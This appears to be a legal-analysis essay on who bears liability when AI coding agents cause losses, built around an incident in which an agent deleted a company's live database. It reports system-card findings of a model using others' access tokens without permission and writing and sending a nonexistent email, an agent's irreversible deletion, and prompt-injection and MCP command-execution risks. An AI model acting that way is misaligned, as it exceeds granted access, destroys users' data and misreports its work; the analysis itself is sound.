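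People also choose which failures to publicise. A customer who blames the vendor has a reason to post about it, while one who left a master password in an open folder may prefer to say nothing. This would make vendors seem to be at fault more often than they are. Vendors can keep disputes private through arbitration and settlements, which would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

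Incident reports almost never cover safeguards that worked. When an access token with narrow permissions blocks a deletion, the only trace is usually an error message in a log. Researchers therefore can't use incident reports to estimate numbers like the 80% and 60% in the worked example. They would need to know how many agents run with and without each safeguard, and how often each group loses data. Vendors and cloud hosts hold many of the necessary records, so a court that applied the economic test would depend heavily on evidence from companies with a stake in the result.

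## Whether an untested connection is normal use or misuse

Even a vendor that could have prevented a loss cheaply may owe nothing if the customer misused its product. Under product liability law, makers are liable for uses they intend or should expect, but usually not for unforeseeable misuse or for changes someone makes after the sale. A similar question arises in contract claims, where terms often exclude use outside the documentation, and in negligence, where defendants are liable only for foreseeable harm. If a company connects an agent to its live database without first testing the connection, the vendor may call that misuse. The customer will reply that the agent is meant to work in business systems.

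### What counts as misuse

| Term | Meaning | Maker's usual position | Example with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A use the maker designed and sold the product for | Liable for defects | Running it on a programmer's computer |
| Foreseeable misuse | A use the maker did not intend but should have expected | Still liable, though the user's carelessness may reduce the award | Approving commands without reading them |
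| Unforeseeable misuse | A use no reasonable maker would have expected | Not liable | Letting it steer a crane |
| Substantial modification | A later change that alters what the product does and how dangerous it is | Not liable for what an outsider's change caused | Rewriting its software to remove the approval step |

In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), California's supreme court made manufacturers strictly liable for products that were unsafe for their intended use. Courts later extended this liability to foreseeable misuse, as In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* explains, but they disagree about which misuse is foreseeable. They have found it foreseeable that people would disable a machine's safety devices, but have reached opposite conclusions about young people who rocked a vending machine until it fell on them. A deployer that switches off its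 agent's approval step looks much like a factory that disables a machine's guard, so a vendor should probably expect it.

A vendor that forbids risky uses in its terms may still be liable for them. Michigan's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961* counts use "contrary to a warning or instruction" as misuse, but it also makes manufacturers liable for reasonably foreseeable misuse, even if they warned against it. In *Iliades v. Dieffenbacher* (2018), a worker had reached into an industrial press behind the light curtain, a sensor meant to stop the machine when someone came too close. A lower court had focused on how careless he was, but the Michigan Supreme Court held that the test was whether the manufacturer knew or should have known of the misuse. The law firm Bowman and Brooke notes that the test applies to what the manufacturer should have known when it made the product. If a vendor updates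 an AI agent every few weeks, that date moves forward with each update.

Misuse can defeat a claim completely because, as Fischer (1979) writes, it normally means the product had no defect. In most US states, carelessness during normal use only reduces the award. A customer that skipped its tests would therefore much prefer a finding of carelessness to one of misuse.

#### Is a connection a modification?

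The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) usefully defines substantial modification, although it gives businesses no compensation. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

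Connecting an agent to a live database clearly increases the risk. But a vendor that supplies the connector can hardly say it did not foresee that customers would use it. The AI LEAD Act's definition would lead to much the same result. Retraining a model on the customer's own data is a harder case, and Hacker describes the legal implications of customising general-purpose models as "highly uncertain".

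### The vendor's argument: nobody tested this system

A vendor can say that it tested a model, or an agent with a standard set of tools, and that the customer then built something else. No vendor can test every setup a customer might build. If an agent has 20 connectors, and the customer can leave each one off, make it read-only or let it write, there are about 3.5 billion possible setups, even before counting differences in data or instructions.

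Vendors cannot test every connection a customer might make, but this is a weaker argument than they might like. A vendor can still test what its agent does when it comes across a stray password or a command it cannot undo, just as a carmaker that cannot test every road tests the brakes in conditions that represent the roads people use.

The argument is stronger when the company supplied only the model. US law generally holds a component maker liable only if the component itself was defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made that product defective. The US District Court (2025) in central Florida applied this rule in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son, a user of the Character.AI chatbot app, died by suicide. She alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model and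 provided the computing infrastructure the app needed. The judge allowed her claim against Google as a component maker to proceed, but indicated that the app's use of technology similar to what Google had published would not have been enough on its own. The ruling assumed that her allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

Sayidali's *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes that suppliers who help customise and integrate their models may be liable for the resulting product. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) would also consider each company's expertise and whether the supplier should have foreseen the specific use. Unless Anthropic helped design Cursor, PocketOS would have to show that the model itself was defective. Anthropic could not rely on the component rule in the same way for its own finished agents.

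Under the European Union's directive, a manufacturer consents to a connection with another company's component if it presents that component as part of its own product, but not merely by making the connection technically possible or recommending certain brands. A directory of other companies' connectors in the vendor's settings menu falls somewhere between these cases. Even if the vendor is not responsible for faults in a connector, a court judging the agent's own safety must consider the foreseeable effects of products that people can be expected to connect to it.

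### The customer's argument: this is the advertised use

Customers can quote the vendors to argue that an untested connection is normal use. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) promises agents that "keep working even when you're not" and move work "across tools". According to AiNews, OpenAI's own accountants use one for parts of the month-end close, including journal entries. Anthropic's head of enterprise product said of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, "You can delegate entire projects", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026). Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* adds that Cowork "integrates with the tools your teams already use".

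The same companies' terms are more cautious. OpenAI's terms for its personal agents require users to supervise the agents and make users responsible for what the agents do. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer decides where human review is appropriate. Users will find it hard to supervise an agent that is marketed as working while they are away. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security company Netskope sponsored, describes agents changing records through commands that "complete before any human reviews them".

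But none of these terms forbids the connection. They instruct the customer to take care with it, so a customer who ignores them has been careless but has not necessarily used the product for a purpose it was not meant for. The advertising is also more qualified than the strongest quotations suggest. OpenAI says in its announcement that workspace agents operate within permissions set by the organisation and ask for approval when needed, and a customer that relies on the announcement has to accept those statements too.

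Some laws expressly make advertising relevant. The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) defines a product's intended purpose partly by the maker's "promotional or sales materials and statements". It also requires makers of software and connected devices to assess cybersecurity risks, taking into account the environment where the product will operate and the assets it needs to protect. Most of these duties start in December 2027. They concern security rather than compensation, but a vendor that has had to assess the risk of connecting to live business systems will find it difficult to argue that the connection was unforeseeable.

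American juries may be even less receptive to a misuse defence. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) write in *USA Trends and Developments* that claimants in AI cases attribute the harm to a design choice, and that disclaimers "fade into the background" at trial. However, they are describing claimants' tactics in cases likely to reach a jury. A dispute between two companies over a database would more often go to an arbitrator who reads the contract closely.

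Providers do plead misuse. TechSpot reports that when the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT and cited terms that forbid users from seeking advice on self-harm. The equivalent for a business would be a use that the contract prohibits, such as sending patients' records through Cursor. Connecting a permitted product to an ordinary company database, through a connector the vendor provides, seems to me neither prohibited nor surprising, and courts should treat it as normal use. The customer's failure to test the connection should count against it as carelessness.

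PocketOS has an even simpler answer to a charge of misuse, because by Crane's account it never connected the agent to the live database.

### How many organisations test first

Published surveys cover agents' access much more than testing, so it is still uncertain what share of organisations test an agent before connecting it. The indirect evidence is not encouraging. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* describes a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Security Point Break (2026) describes what appears to be the same survey, with the access-management company Aembit as a partner, and reports that nearly three-quarters of respondents said agents often get more access than they need. Only 15% said agents were not in production environments.

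Çıtak (2026), in *Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems*, describes a survey of 235 security leaders at large companies by Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, which sells identity management. AI tools had access to core business systems at 71% of the companies, but only 16% governed that access effectively. Fewer than half of the more than 300 security executives surveyed for Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) could confidently say what their agents could access. BetaNews' *Rapid adoption of agentic AI runs ahead of security readiness* reports that, among surveyed organisations without a written policy, 79% had deployed agents.

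Aembit, Saviynt and Okta all sell remedies for the problems these surveys found. A company can also test an agent carefully without having a written policy on it. According to 24x7, a survey by Apono, another access-management company, found some caution, with security leaders adding controls as agents approached production.

These figures still help a customer accused of misuse. If most companies give agents too much access, vendors should expect it. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. But the figures do not excuse a careless customer, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners responsible for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few other tugs carried them.

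### What each side can test

A provider can run enough trials on mock systems to measure rare failures, but only the deployer can test the agent with the deployer's own data, permissions and tools.

A reasonable trial would have roughly these steps:

1. **Work on a copy.** The copy needs its own credentials, and the agent should run on a machine that holds no live ones. PocketOS's agent was working in a copy of the software, but it could read a token that worked on the real thing. The deployer can also plant a fake credential and see whether the agent tries to use it.
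2. **Start with read-only access.** The agent proposes changes, and staff compare them with what they would have done. The health-records company Epic took a similar approach, VentureBeat reports. It first offered summaries of medical records with links to the sources, so that clinicians could check them, and introduced more autonomous agents later.
3. **Add permissions in stages.** Changes that are easy to reverse come first, with a daily limit, and deletions and payments come last, if at all. Vendors increasingly provide the settings for this. Anthropic lets administrators restrict the actions available through each connector, and The Decoder reports that users of OpenAI's workspace agents decide when an agent needs permission.
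4. **Practise a rollback.** Someone deletes part of the copy on purpose and times the recovery. A drill that deleted a whole volume would have shown PocketOS that its backups disappeared too.
5. **Repeat the trial after each model update**, or at least the parts that involve destructive actions.

AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces workspace agents in ChatGPT to automate team tasks* notes that ChatGPT helps users test a new agent before they deploy it. Because this makes testing easier, a customer that did none will find it harder to explain why.

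A trial of this kind is good at finding a wrong permission, which fails the same way every time, but it can easily miss rare mistakes by the model. If an agent completes 200 test tasks without a serious error, the deployer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1.5%, which at 2,000 tasks a year could still mean nearly 30 serious errors. An ordinary trial at PocketOS would probably have missed the behaviour that caused the deletion, because the agent used the token only after an unusual login problem. A search for stored credentials, however, should have found the token. A court should ask whether the customer skipped a test that would have revealed the danger, and give much less weight to a skipped test that would probably have found nothing.

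### When the model changes after the test

Software often calls a model by a general name, and the vendor decides which version that name refers to. When the vendor switches versions, the customer's software sends the same requests but gets responses from a different model. An integrator can also rewrite the system prompt or tool descriptions. Suppose the old version always asked before deleting a file, and the new one finishes more tasks partly because it asks less often. The permissions haven't changed since the trial, but the trial results no longer describe the agent the deployer is running. If the vendor made the change without telling the deployer, the deployer has no reason to repeat the trial.

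Under the European Union's directive, manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. This defence is not available when the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, so a vendor that makes an agent dangerous through an update remains liable to an injured person. By the same reasoning, a vendor in a contract or negligence dispute should not be able to blame a business customer for running an untested system if it was untested because the vendor had updated it without notice.

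Some providers offer versions that stay the same until the provider retires them. This keeps the deployer's tests valid, but a company that stays on an old version misses fixes, including better resistance to prompt injection. The directive allows courts to reduce compensation for people who negligently fail to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A deployer needs advance notice and an overlap between versions so that it can test the new one while the old one is still running.

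### Writing the answer into the contract

Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* proposes separating the risk of producing something with AI from the risk of using it afterwards. In the law firm's example, a vendor uses AI to write a software module. The vendor is liable for a security flaw that was present when the code was delivered and tested. The customer takes the risk if it puts the code into an untested environment or changes it without rechecking it. Customers are also responsible for the data and instructions they supply, and for any human review they agreed to do.

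This works well for finished code, which stays the same until someone edits it, but an agent keeps producing new commands after delivery in response to whatever it finds. A tendency to delete things as a shortcut may be present on delivery but do harm only in an environment the customer never tested, so both halves of the rule apply at once. The parties would need to add a term for that case, such as making the vendor responsible for any destructive action outside the assigned task, even in an untested environment, with reduced liability if the customer skipped an agreed test.

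Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) covers contracts in which an integrator builds AI agents into a company's systems. It advises the parties to begin with the business process and specify which tasks the agent will perform, which decisions it may make and where a person must review them. These terms would prevent most disputes about intended use.

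The firm warns that, for acceptance, "a single successful test is not enough", because the same agent can respond differently each time. It suggests measuring accuracy and speed across an agreed set of tasks, with a threshold for each, and then monitoring the agent's performance in the company's operations. But averages can hide the most serious failures. An agent that gets 98% of 1,000 tasks right passes a 98% threshold even if one of its 20 failures erased a database. Contracts should set a separate limit for destructive actions, probably zero during the trial, and keep deletion rights restricted afterwards, because a trial without destructive actions does not rule out rare ones later.

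Mayer Brown recommends that the company and the integrator jointly manage later material changes to model versions, prompts and permissions, and agree on who can suspend the agent or roll back a release. It would generally place more of the risk on whoever had the right and practical ability to make a decision. However, it assumes that the company buys the AI tools directly from their providers, and it expects integrators to resist broad guarantees because they do not control third-party model changes. The provider's standard terms may not guarantee the model's behaviour either, in which case the customer bears the effects of an update. A customer with little bargaining power should probably make advance notice of model changes its first request, because without it the customer cannot tell when its tests are out of date.

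## Whether warning customers of a known failure shifts the risk to them

In February 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on its testing of the model. Eleven weeks later, the model issued the command that deleted PocketOS's database. The card described the model finding someone else's access token and using it without asking, because it had no login of its own for the task. Crane's account of what happened at PocketOS is very similar. Anthropic could argue that it had publicly disclosed the risk. PocketOS could reply that nobody had shown it the card, and that Anthropic kept supplying a model it knew could behave this way.

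### What the law expects of a warning

In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant has to show that the maker knew or should have known of the risk. California's supreme court held in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, that even under strict liability a maker only has to warn of risks that were known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge of the time. Courts generally expect a maker to know what an expert in its field would know. An AI vendor therefore can't defend itself by saying it didn't know about published research, and it would struggle to explain overlooking a pattern in its own customers' complaints.

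The warning must also be adequate. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the proposed AI LEAD Act follows traditional law on what counts as adequate. The warning must be one that a reasonably prudent person would have given about foreseeable risks, with enough information for ordinary users to understand them. The bill would also treat a product's warnings as inadequate if the product broke a safety rule about the same risk.

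The warning "AI can make mistakes" is true of every model and suggests no particular precaution, whereas a programmer who read "If its login fails, this agent may search your computer for another one" would know to move the tokens. A vendor can also warn too much. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a federal appeals court pointed out that each extra item on a label makes users less likely to notice the others. If a vendor lists 200 possible failures and only five matter, it has arguably not warned customers about those five.

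Makers don't have to warn of obvious dangers. The AI LEAD Act keeps this exception but presumes that risks are not obvious to users under 18. Most business customers know that an AI model can be wrong, but few would guess that an agent might use a password it happened to find.

People may recognize a danger without knowing how to avoid it. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1999), a 17-year-old lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. Judge Guido Calabresi wrote for a federal appeals court that everyone knows a grinder is dangerous, but a worker may not know that guards exist and that he should refuse to work without one. New York's highest court had already decided that removing the guard could rule out a claim about the grinder's design but did not rule out a claim about the failure to warn. Between the two companies, the jury assigned 5% of the responsibility to the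 manufacturer and 95% to the employer. A vendor whose customer had switched off the approval step might face a similar claim and bear a similarly small share.

#### Expert buyers and intermediaries

Under the sophisticated-user rule, a maker need not warn trained people about dangers already known in their trade. California adopted the rule in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), where an air-conditioning technician complained that nobody had warned him that heating a common refrigerant can produce a toxic gas. The court asked what technicians in general should have known, so his own ignorance did not help him. Vendors of coding agents would argue that programmers know not to leave powerful tokens in readable files. That is a fair answer to a claim about tokens in general, but it is weaker when the claim concerns how a particular model behaves, because programmers cannot know what only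 the provider has observed.

A different rule covers warnings that pass through someone else. The maker of a prescription drug usually has to warn the doctor, called the learned intermediary, who decides what to tell the patient. For other products, California's supreme court held in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016) that a supplier can sometimes rely on a knowledgeable buyer to pass warnings on. The supplier must have warned the buyer or known that the buyer was aware of the specific danger, and must have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the product's users.

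Anthropic could use this rule if PocketOS complained that it had received no warning. Anysphere, which built Cursor, is an expert buyer, and the system card was public. But the rule would move the duty to warn to Anysphere, which would then have to explain why it hadn't told its customers about the behaviour or built a safeguard against it.

#### Warnings after the sale

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of US law, would require a seller to warn customers after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. That depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify and reach its customers, whether it can assume they are unaware of the risk, and whether the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. Not every state accepts such a duty, partly because tracing the buyers of a 20-year-old machine is expensive.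 That objection is weaker for an AI vendor, which has its customers' email addresses and can put a message on their screens.

Finally, a failure-to-warn claim requires that a better warning could have prevented the harm. Many states presume that the user would have followed such a warning, and the maker can try to prove otherwise. Crane has said he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. That statement would help PocketOS, though a vendor could ask whether he had heeded other warnings about stored credentials.

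Courts developed most of these rules for physical injuries, and a business that has lost only data or money will often have to rely on its contract. A warning can also help the vendor under the contract. OpenAI and Anysphere, for example, promise some customers that their products will match the documentation. The more failures the documentation describes, the harder it is for a customer to show that a failure broke that promise.

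### Why a warning may not be enough

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an older summary of US law, allowed sellers to assume that people would read and follow warnings. Under that rule, a product was not defective if it was safe when used as the warning directed. The newer *Restatement* rejects that approach. A maker that can reasonably design a danger out of a product should do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place.

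Texas, whose law governs Anysphere's master agreement, took the newer approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A tyre exploded and injured a mechanic as he fitted it to a rim of the wrong size. The tyre carried a prominent label warning against this, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air. The jury found the tyre defective because a safer design was available, even though it did not fault the warning, and the state's supreme court upheld the verdict.

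People get tired, skim warnings and forget them, and a maker knows this when it chooses between a warning and a safer design. An approval step before deletions works even if the customer has read nothing. If the vendor could have added one cheaply, a paragraph in the documentation about unexpected deletions shouldn't release it from liability. The customer may still bear more of the fault for ignoring advice that would have prevented the loss.

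Vendors have a better argument when nobody knows how to remove the danger. The 1965 *Restatement* made an exception for "unavoidably unsafe" products, which were not defective if they were properly prepared and came with a proper warning. One example was the early rabies vaccine, which could cause terrible side effects but was far better than untreated rabies. A provider might argue that a model's susceptibility to prompt injection is also unavoidable, but the argument would have to cover the whole product. Even if nobody can train a model to ignore every malicious instruction, the company that builds the agent can limit what the model can do after reading one.

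### Notice to the customer, proof against the vendor

A vendor's warning about a known failure can help either side in a lawsuit. Once a customer knows that an agent sometimes deletes files, connecting it to the only copy of a database looks careless, and a court may reduce the customer's damages or decide that the customer accepted the risk. But the vendor can no longer claim that the failure was unforeseeable. This matters in California, where AB 316 bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously but lets defendants dispute what they could have foreseen.

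Disclosure may also help a customer prove gross negligence and so avoid a liability cap, because a published system card is much easier to obtain than a vendor's internal messages. But the card proves only what the provider knew, and PocketOS's claim against Anysphere would need evidence that Anysphere had read the card or seen the same behaviour in Cursor. Knowledge alone also isn't gross negligence, because a company that finds a failure, publishes it and works on a fix has taken some care.

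If courts treated every disclosure as an admission, vendors would be tempted to test less and publish less. In the US, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence partly addresses this problem. It generally prevents a claimant from using safety measures taken after an injury, including new warnings, to prove that the product was defective or needed a warning. However, the rule does not protect a vendor against a claim by a customer who is injured after the disclosure. Anthropic's openness has already made it look worse on METR's list of incidents. A sensible court would give a vendor some credit for publishing a failure but hold it liable for failing to make an easy fix.

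### What two system cards disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a coding model with a system card on 5 February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, respectively. Both companies have since released newer models, but these cards are better evidence of what a buyer could have learned before the PocketOS deletion.

Anthropic reported in its system card that Opus 4.6 was at times too eager to finish a job. In internal trials, an employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, where it had no login. The model found another user's token and used it, aware that it belonged to someone else. In another case, it used a token for the messaging service Slack that it had found on the computer. When testers asked the model to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes wrote one and sent it. These examples are unusually specific, but a buyer cannot tell from them how often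 to expect such behaviour in its own systems.

In its card, OpenAI recognises data destruction as a risk of coding agents and explains that a harmless-sounding request, such as tidying a folder, can lead an agent to run a command that permanently deletes work. OpenAI trained the model to avoid this and published a test score, which was better than earlier models' scores but not perfect. Buyers can use the score to compare models, but not to estimate the chance of losing a particular database.

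The product documentation is more general. Anthropic's guidance for Claude Code warned that letting the agent run commands without approval could lead to data loss or theft. OpenAI's documentation for Codex, its coding agent, warned that internet access risks prompt injection and leaked secrets. Both products put the word "dangerously" in the name of the option that turns approvals off. That is probably the most effective warning, because users have to type it when they take the risk.

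| Document | Relevant failures | How specific | Would an ordinary buyer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 system card | Using other people's tokens; acting without permission | Describes individual cases | Probably not; it runs to about 200 pages |
| Claude Code guidance | Data loss and theft when approvals are off | General, but tied to a setting | Likely when changing the setting |
| GPT-5.3-Codex system card | Deleting or corrupting data | Names types of command and gives a test score | Probably not |
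| Codex documentation | Prompt injection and leaked secrets | General, but tied to internet access | Likely when turning on access |

So the detailed information was in documents that researchers read, while buyers were more likely to see the general warnings. PocketOS was even further removed, because it used the model through Cursor and had no reason to open the guidance for Claude Code. A court applying the ordinary test of adequacy could easily find that the system card alone had not warned a small car-rental software company of anything. A more effective warning would be a short message when the customer first connects the agent, telling them that the model has used stray credentials it found and advising them to remove any from the machine.

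#### Prompt injection as a permanent risk

The newsletter secureagentics reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and some AI developers think prompt injection may be a permanent weakness. In December 2025, the Centre warned that developers may never be able to eliminate it as they can older attacks on databases. OpenAI wrote that month that it did not expect anyone to solve the problem completely, and compared it to scams on the web.

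These statements make it hard for a customer to claim surprise, and equally hard for an integrator to justify a product that lets one hostile email trigger a payment. A vendor that expects some attacks to succeed should design the product with that in mind. A customer who has read the warning can do little to change how the product works internally.

According to the newsletter secureagentics, a January 2026 report on agents by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, also acknowledged that making end users responsible for governance is unlikely to work in every case, and suggested that suppliers may eventually have to build in strong controls before deployment. For now, the newsletter expects the deploying organisation to be held responsible for a leak of personal data, since it normally decides why and how the data is used.

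### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

In April 2026, a dispute over MCP, the standard that connects models to tools, raised the question of how far a supplier can leave a known danger for its customers to handle. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* described a weakness in the official software kits that developers use to build MCP products. Under some conditions, an outsider could run commands of their choice on a computer running such a product. OX said it had done this on six live platforms and that other companies had issued fixes after its reports. OX sells security products, and its figure of 200,000 affected servers is an upper estimate, far above the roughly 7,000 it found publicly reachable.

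OX says it repeatedly asked Anthropic to fix the problem at its source, and that Anthropic declined because the behaviour was "expected". By OX's account, Anthropic considered the design a secure default and held developers responsible for checking what they passed to it. Anthropic published no statement of its own, and VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* cautions that "expected" is the only word Anthropic put on record and that the rest of this reasoning comes from OX.

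The position has a technical basis, because this part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) exists to run commands that start programs on the user's own computer. The MCP project's security policy lists some intentional behaviours that it does not count as vulnerabilities, including a category of attacks on this kind of local connection. To address a related danger, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed that applications should get the user's explicit consent before running any command to install a local MCP server, and the project adopted the proposal. Under that rule, the integrator has to provide the safeguard and the user has to judge the request.

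SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that Anthropic apparently responded only by changing its security guidance to recommend using MCP adapters "with caution". In OX's view, this left the flaw in place and shifted responsibility to developers. SecurityWeek considers it fair to hold developers responsible for the security of what they build, and notes that GitHub's own installation withstood OX's tests. But so many others failed that relying on each developer for security had not worked.

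"With caution" is a weak warning under failure-to-warn law because it doesn't identify the danger or the precaution, although expert developers could find both in OX's report. The dispute over design is harder to decide. OX proposed several alternatives, such as allowing only approved commands or making developers deliberately switch on a "dangerous mode". If one of these would have preserved the feature's legitimate uses at modest cost, the argument for changing the shared code once, for everyone, is strong. No court has yet considered whether such an alternative was reasonable.

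Calling the behaviour expected also made it almost impossible for Anthropic to argue later that it could not have foreseen the harm. It might have other defences, since MCP is free software and product liability usually applies to companies that sell products. Anthropic had also handed control of the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, by the time Tom's Hardware published *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. A business that suffered a break-in through an MCP connector would have an easier claim against the company that sold it the product containing the connector than against Anthropic, because the seller had the published warning and could have added a check.

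### What companies tell investors about AI failures

Little research examines whether vendors warn their customers before things go wrong. The nearest large study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), concerns warnings to investors. It covers 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). US law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important.

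AI models sorted the incidents and the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and human coders checked samples. The researchers then looked at whether the company that provided or used the AI had disclosed that type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so in its next filing. They could do this for 1,901 incidents.

| Was the type of risk in the company's filings? | Incidents | Share |
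|---|---|---|
| Both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors, unreliable behaviour and security weaknesses, but for 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The share of system failures that companies never disclosed fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26.

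Companies' filings had covered the risk beforehand in 24% of incidents where the company had only deployed the AI system, compared with 58% where it had provided the system. Deployers may not see AI as a separate risk, or they may rely on general language about faulty products. Companies rarely made their disclosures more specific after an incident. Among the 845 incidents whose risk they had disclosed throughout, they left the relevant passage unchanged in 45% and made only changes that added nothing about the risk in another 44%. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of all 1,901 incidents. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks, but described the danger as a possibility after it had already materialised.

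The study is limited as evidence about customer warnings, because filings inform shareholders, and a company may give its customers better or worse warnings elsewhere. The sample leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, and Anthropic, which they link to many. Incident databases also depend on press coverage. A general sentence about AI errors could count as disclosure of a particular error, so Allmendinger and colleagues treat the disclosed half as an upper limit. If filings are this general even though companies are legally liable for misstatements in them, a customer should not assume that a vendor's standard warnings reflect the latest incidents.

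### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

Some vendors rely on a broader kind of notice, the idea that everyone knows AI output needs checking. A German court rejected that argument on 28 May 2026 in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results (LG München I, 2026).

A Munich publishing house and an affiliated company found that searching for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for a scam produced a Google AI overview with the answer "yes". The overview contained claims that they lured customers into subscriptions and changed names to avoid detection. Google's autocomplete had suggested the search. The overview had mixed the publishers up with unrelated businesses, and none of the linked pages made that connection. The publishers complained to Google on 2 February, and Google asked for more information three weeks later.

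Google argued that sensible users could see from the links that the overview was based on other people's pages, and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that users could check the overview and might even know they should. But a person who makes a false statement is normally liable for it even if the audience could have discovered the truth with more research. German courts apply the same principle to newspaper headlines, since many people read no further. The overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and check every link.

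The court ordered Google to stop making most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. In *AI and Liability* (2026), Schneier welcomes the pressure this puts on Google to make such errors rare. Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

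Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, concludes broadly that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public now "owns what that system says". He points to decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that reached similar results under other laws. But the Munich decision is an interim order from a court of first instance, and Google was preparing to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). The Hamm case may settle more, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

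The ruling is also narrow. It protects the reputation of the companies the overview described, so it does not directly address harm from an agent's actions, such as deleting a database. The publishers obtained an order to stop rather than damages, and that order did not require them to prove that Google had been careless. Google both built and ran the AI, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between a provider and a deployer. A bank whose chatbot used another company's model might be liable for the chatbot's statements under similar reasoning, but a claim against the model's provider would be less certain.

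A warning can shift risk only to someone who received it and could act on it. In the Google ruling, the publishers had accepted no terms and received no warning, so what Google's users knew about AI could not reduce the publishers' rights. Similarly, a notice from Anysphere might count against PocketOS, but not against the rental firms, which never saw it and had no chance to act on it.

It is harder to tell what a clearer label would have changed. The court mentioned that there was no hint of unreliability, so a prominent caution might help Google in a later case. But the judges' main point was that a false statement is not excused because users could check it, and a small disclaimer under a confidently worded answer would probably not overcome that reasoning.

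### Trading disclosure for immunity: the RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, the US Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), would give developers much more legal protection for disclosure than ordinary law does. A developer that published enough about its product would be immune from civil claims over the product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used it to serve a client. Errors include harmful actions as well as false statements.

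To qualify, the developer would have to do three things:

- publish a model card covering training data, tests, intended uses and limitations
- publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the system prompt and the guidance given to people who rate its answers
- give professionals clear and conspicuous documentation of known limitations and failure modes.

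The developer could black out trade secrets unrelated to safety if it explained each redaction in writing. It would have 30 days to update its disclosures after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its medical-records agent sometimes merges patients who share a name. If a patient is harmed on 20 March, the developer probably keeps its immunity, unless a court finds that the developer acted recklessly or that its documentation was already inadequate. If the developer still hasn't updated its disclosures by 31 March and a patient is harmed in April, it loses the immunity, but only if the missing update caused the harm.

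#### The case for the bill

Senator Cynthia Lummis argues in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that predictable rules would encourage safer AI and leave professionals in charge of their own judgement. Professionals already have a duty to check the tools they use, and they know the client's case, which the developer does not. Her bill would give them information that developers often keep private. A doctor who knew that an agent sometimes merged records could check for it, and an injured patient could still sue the doctor, who usually carries insurance.

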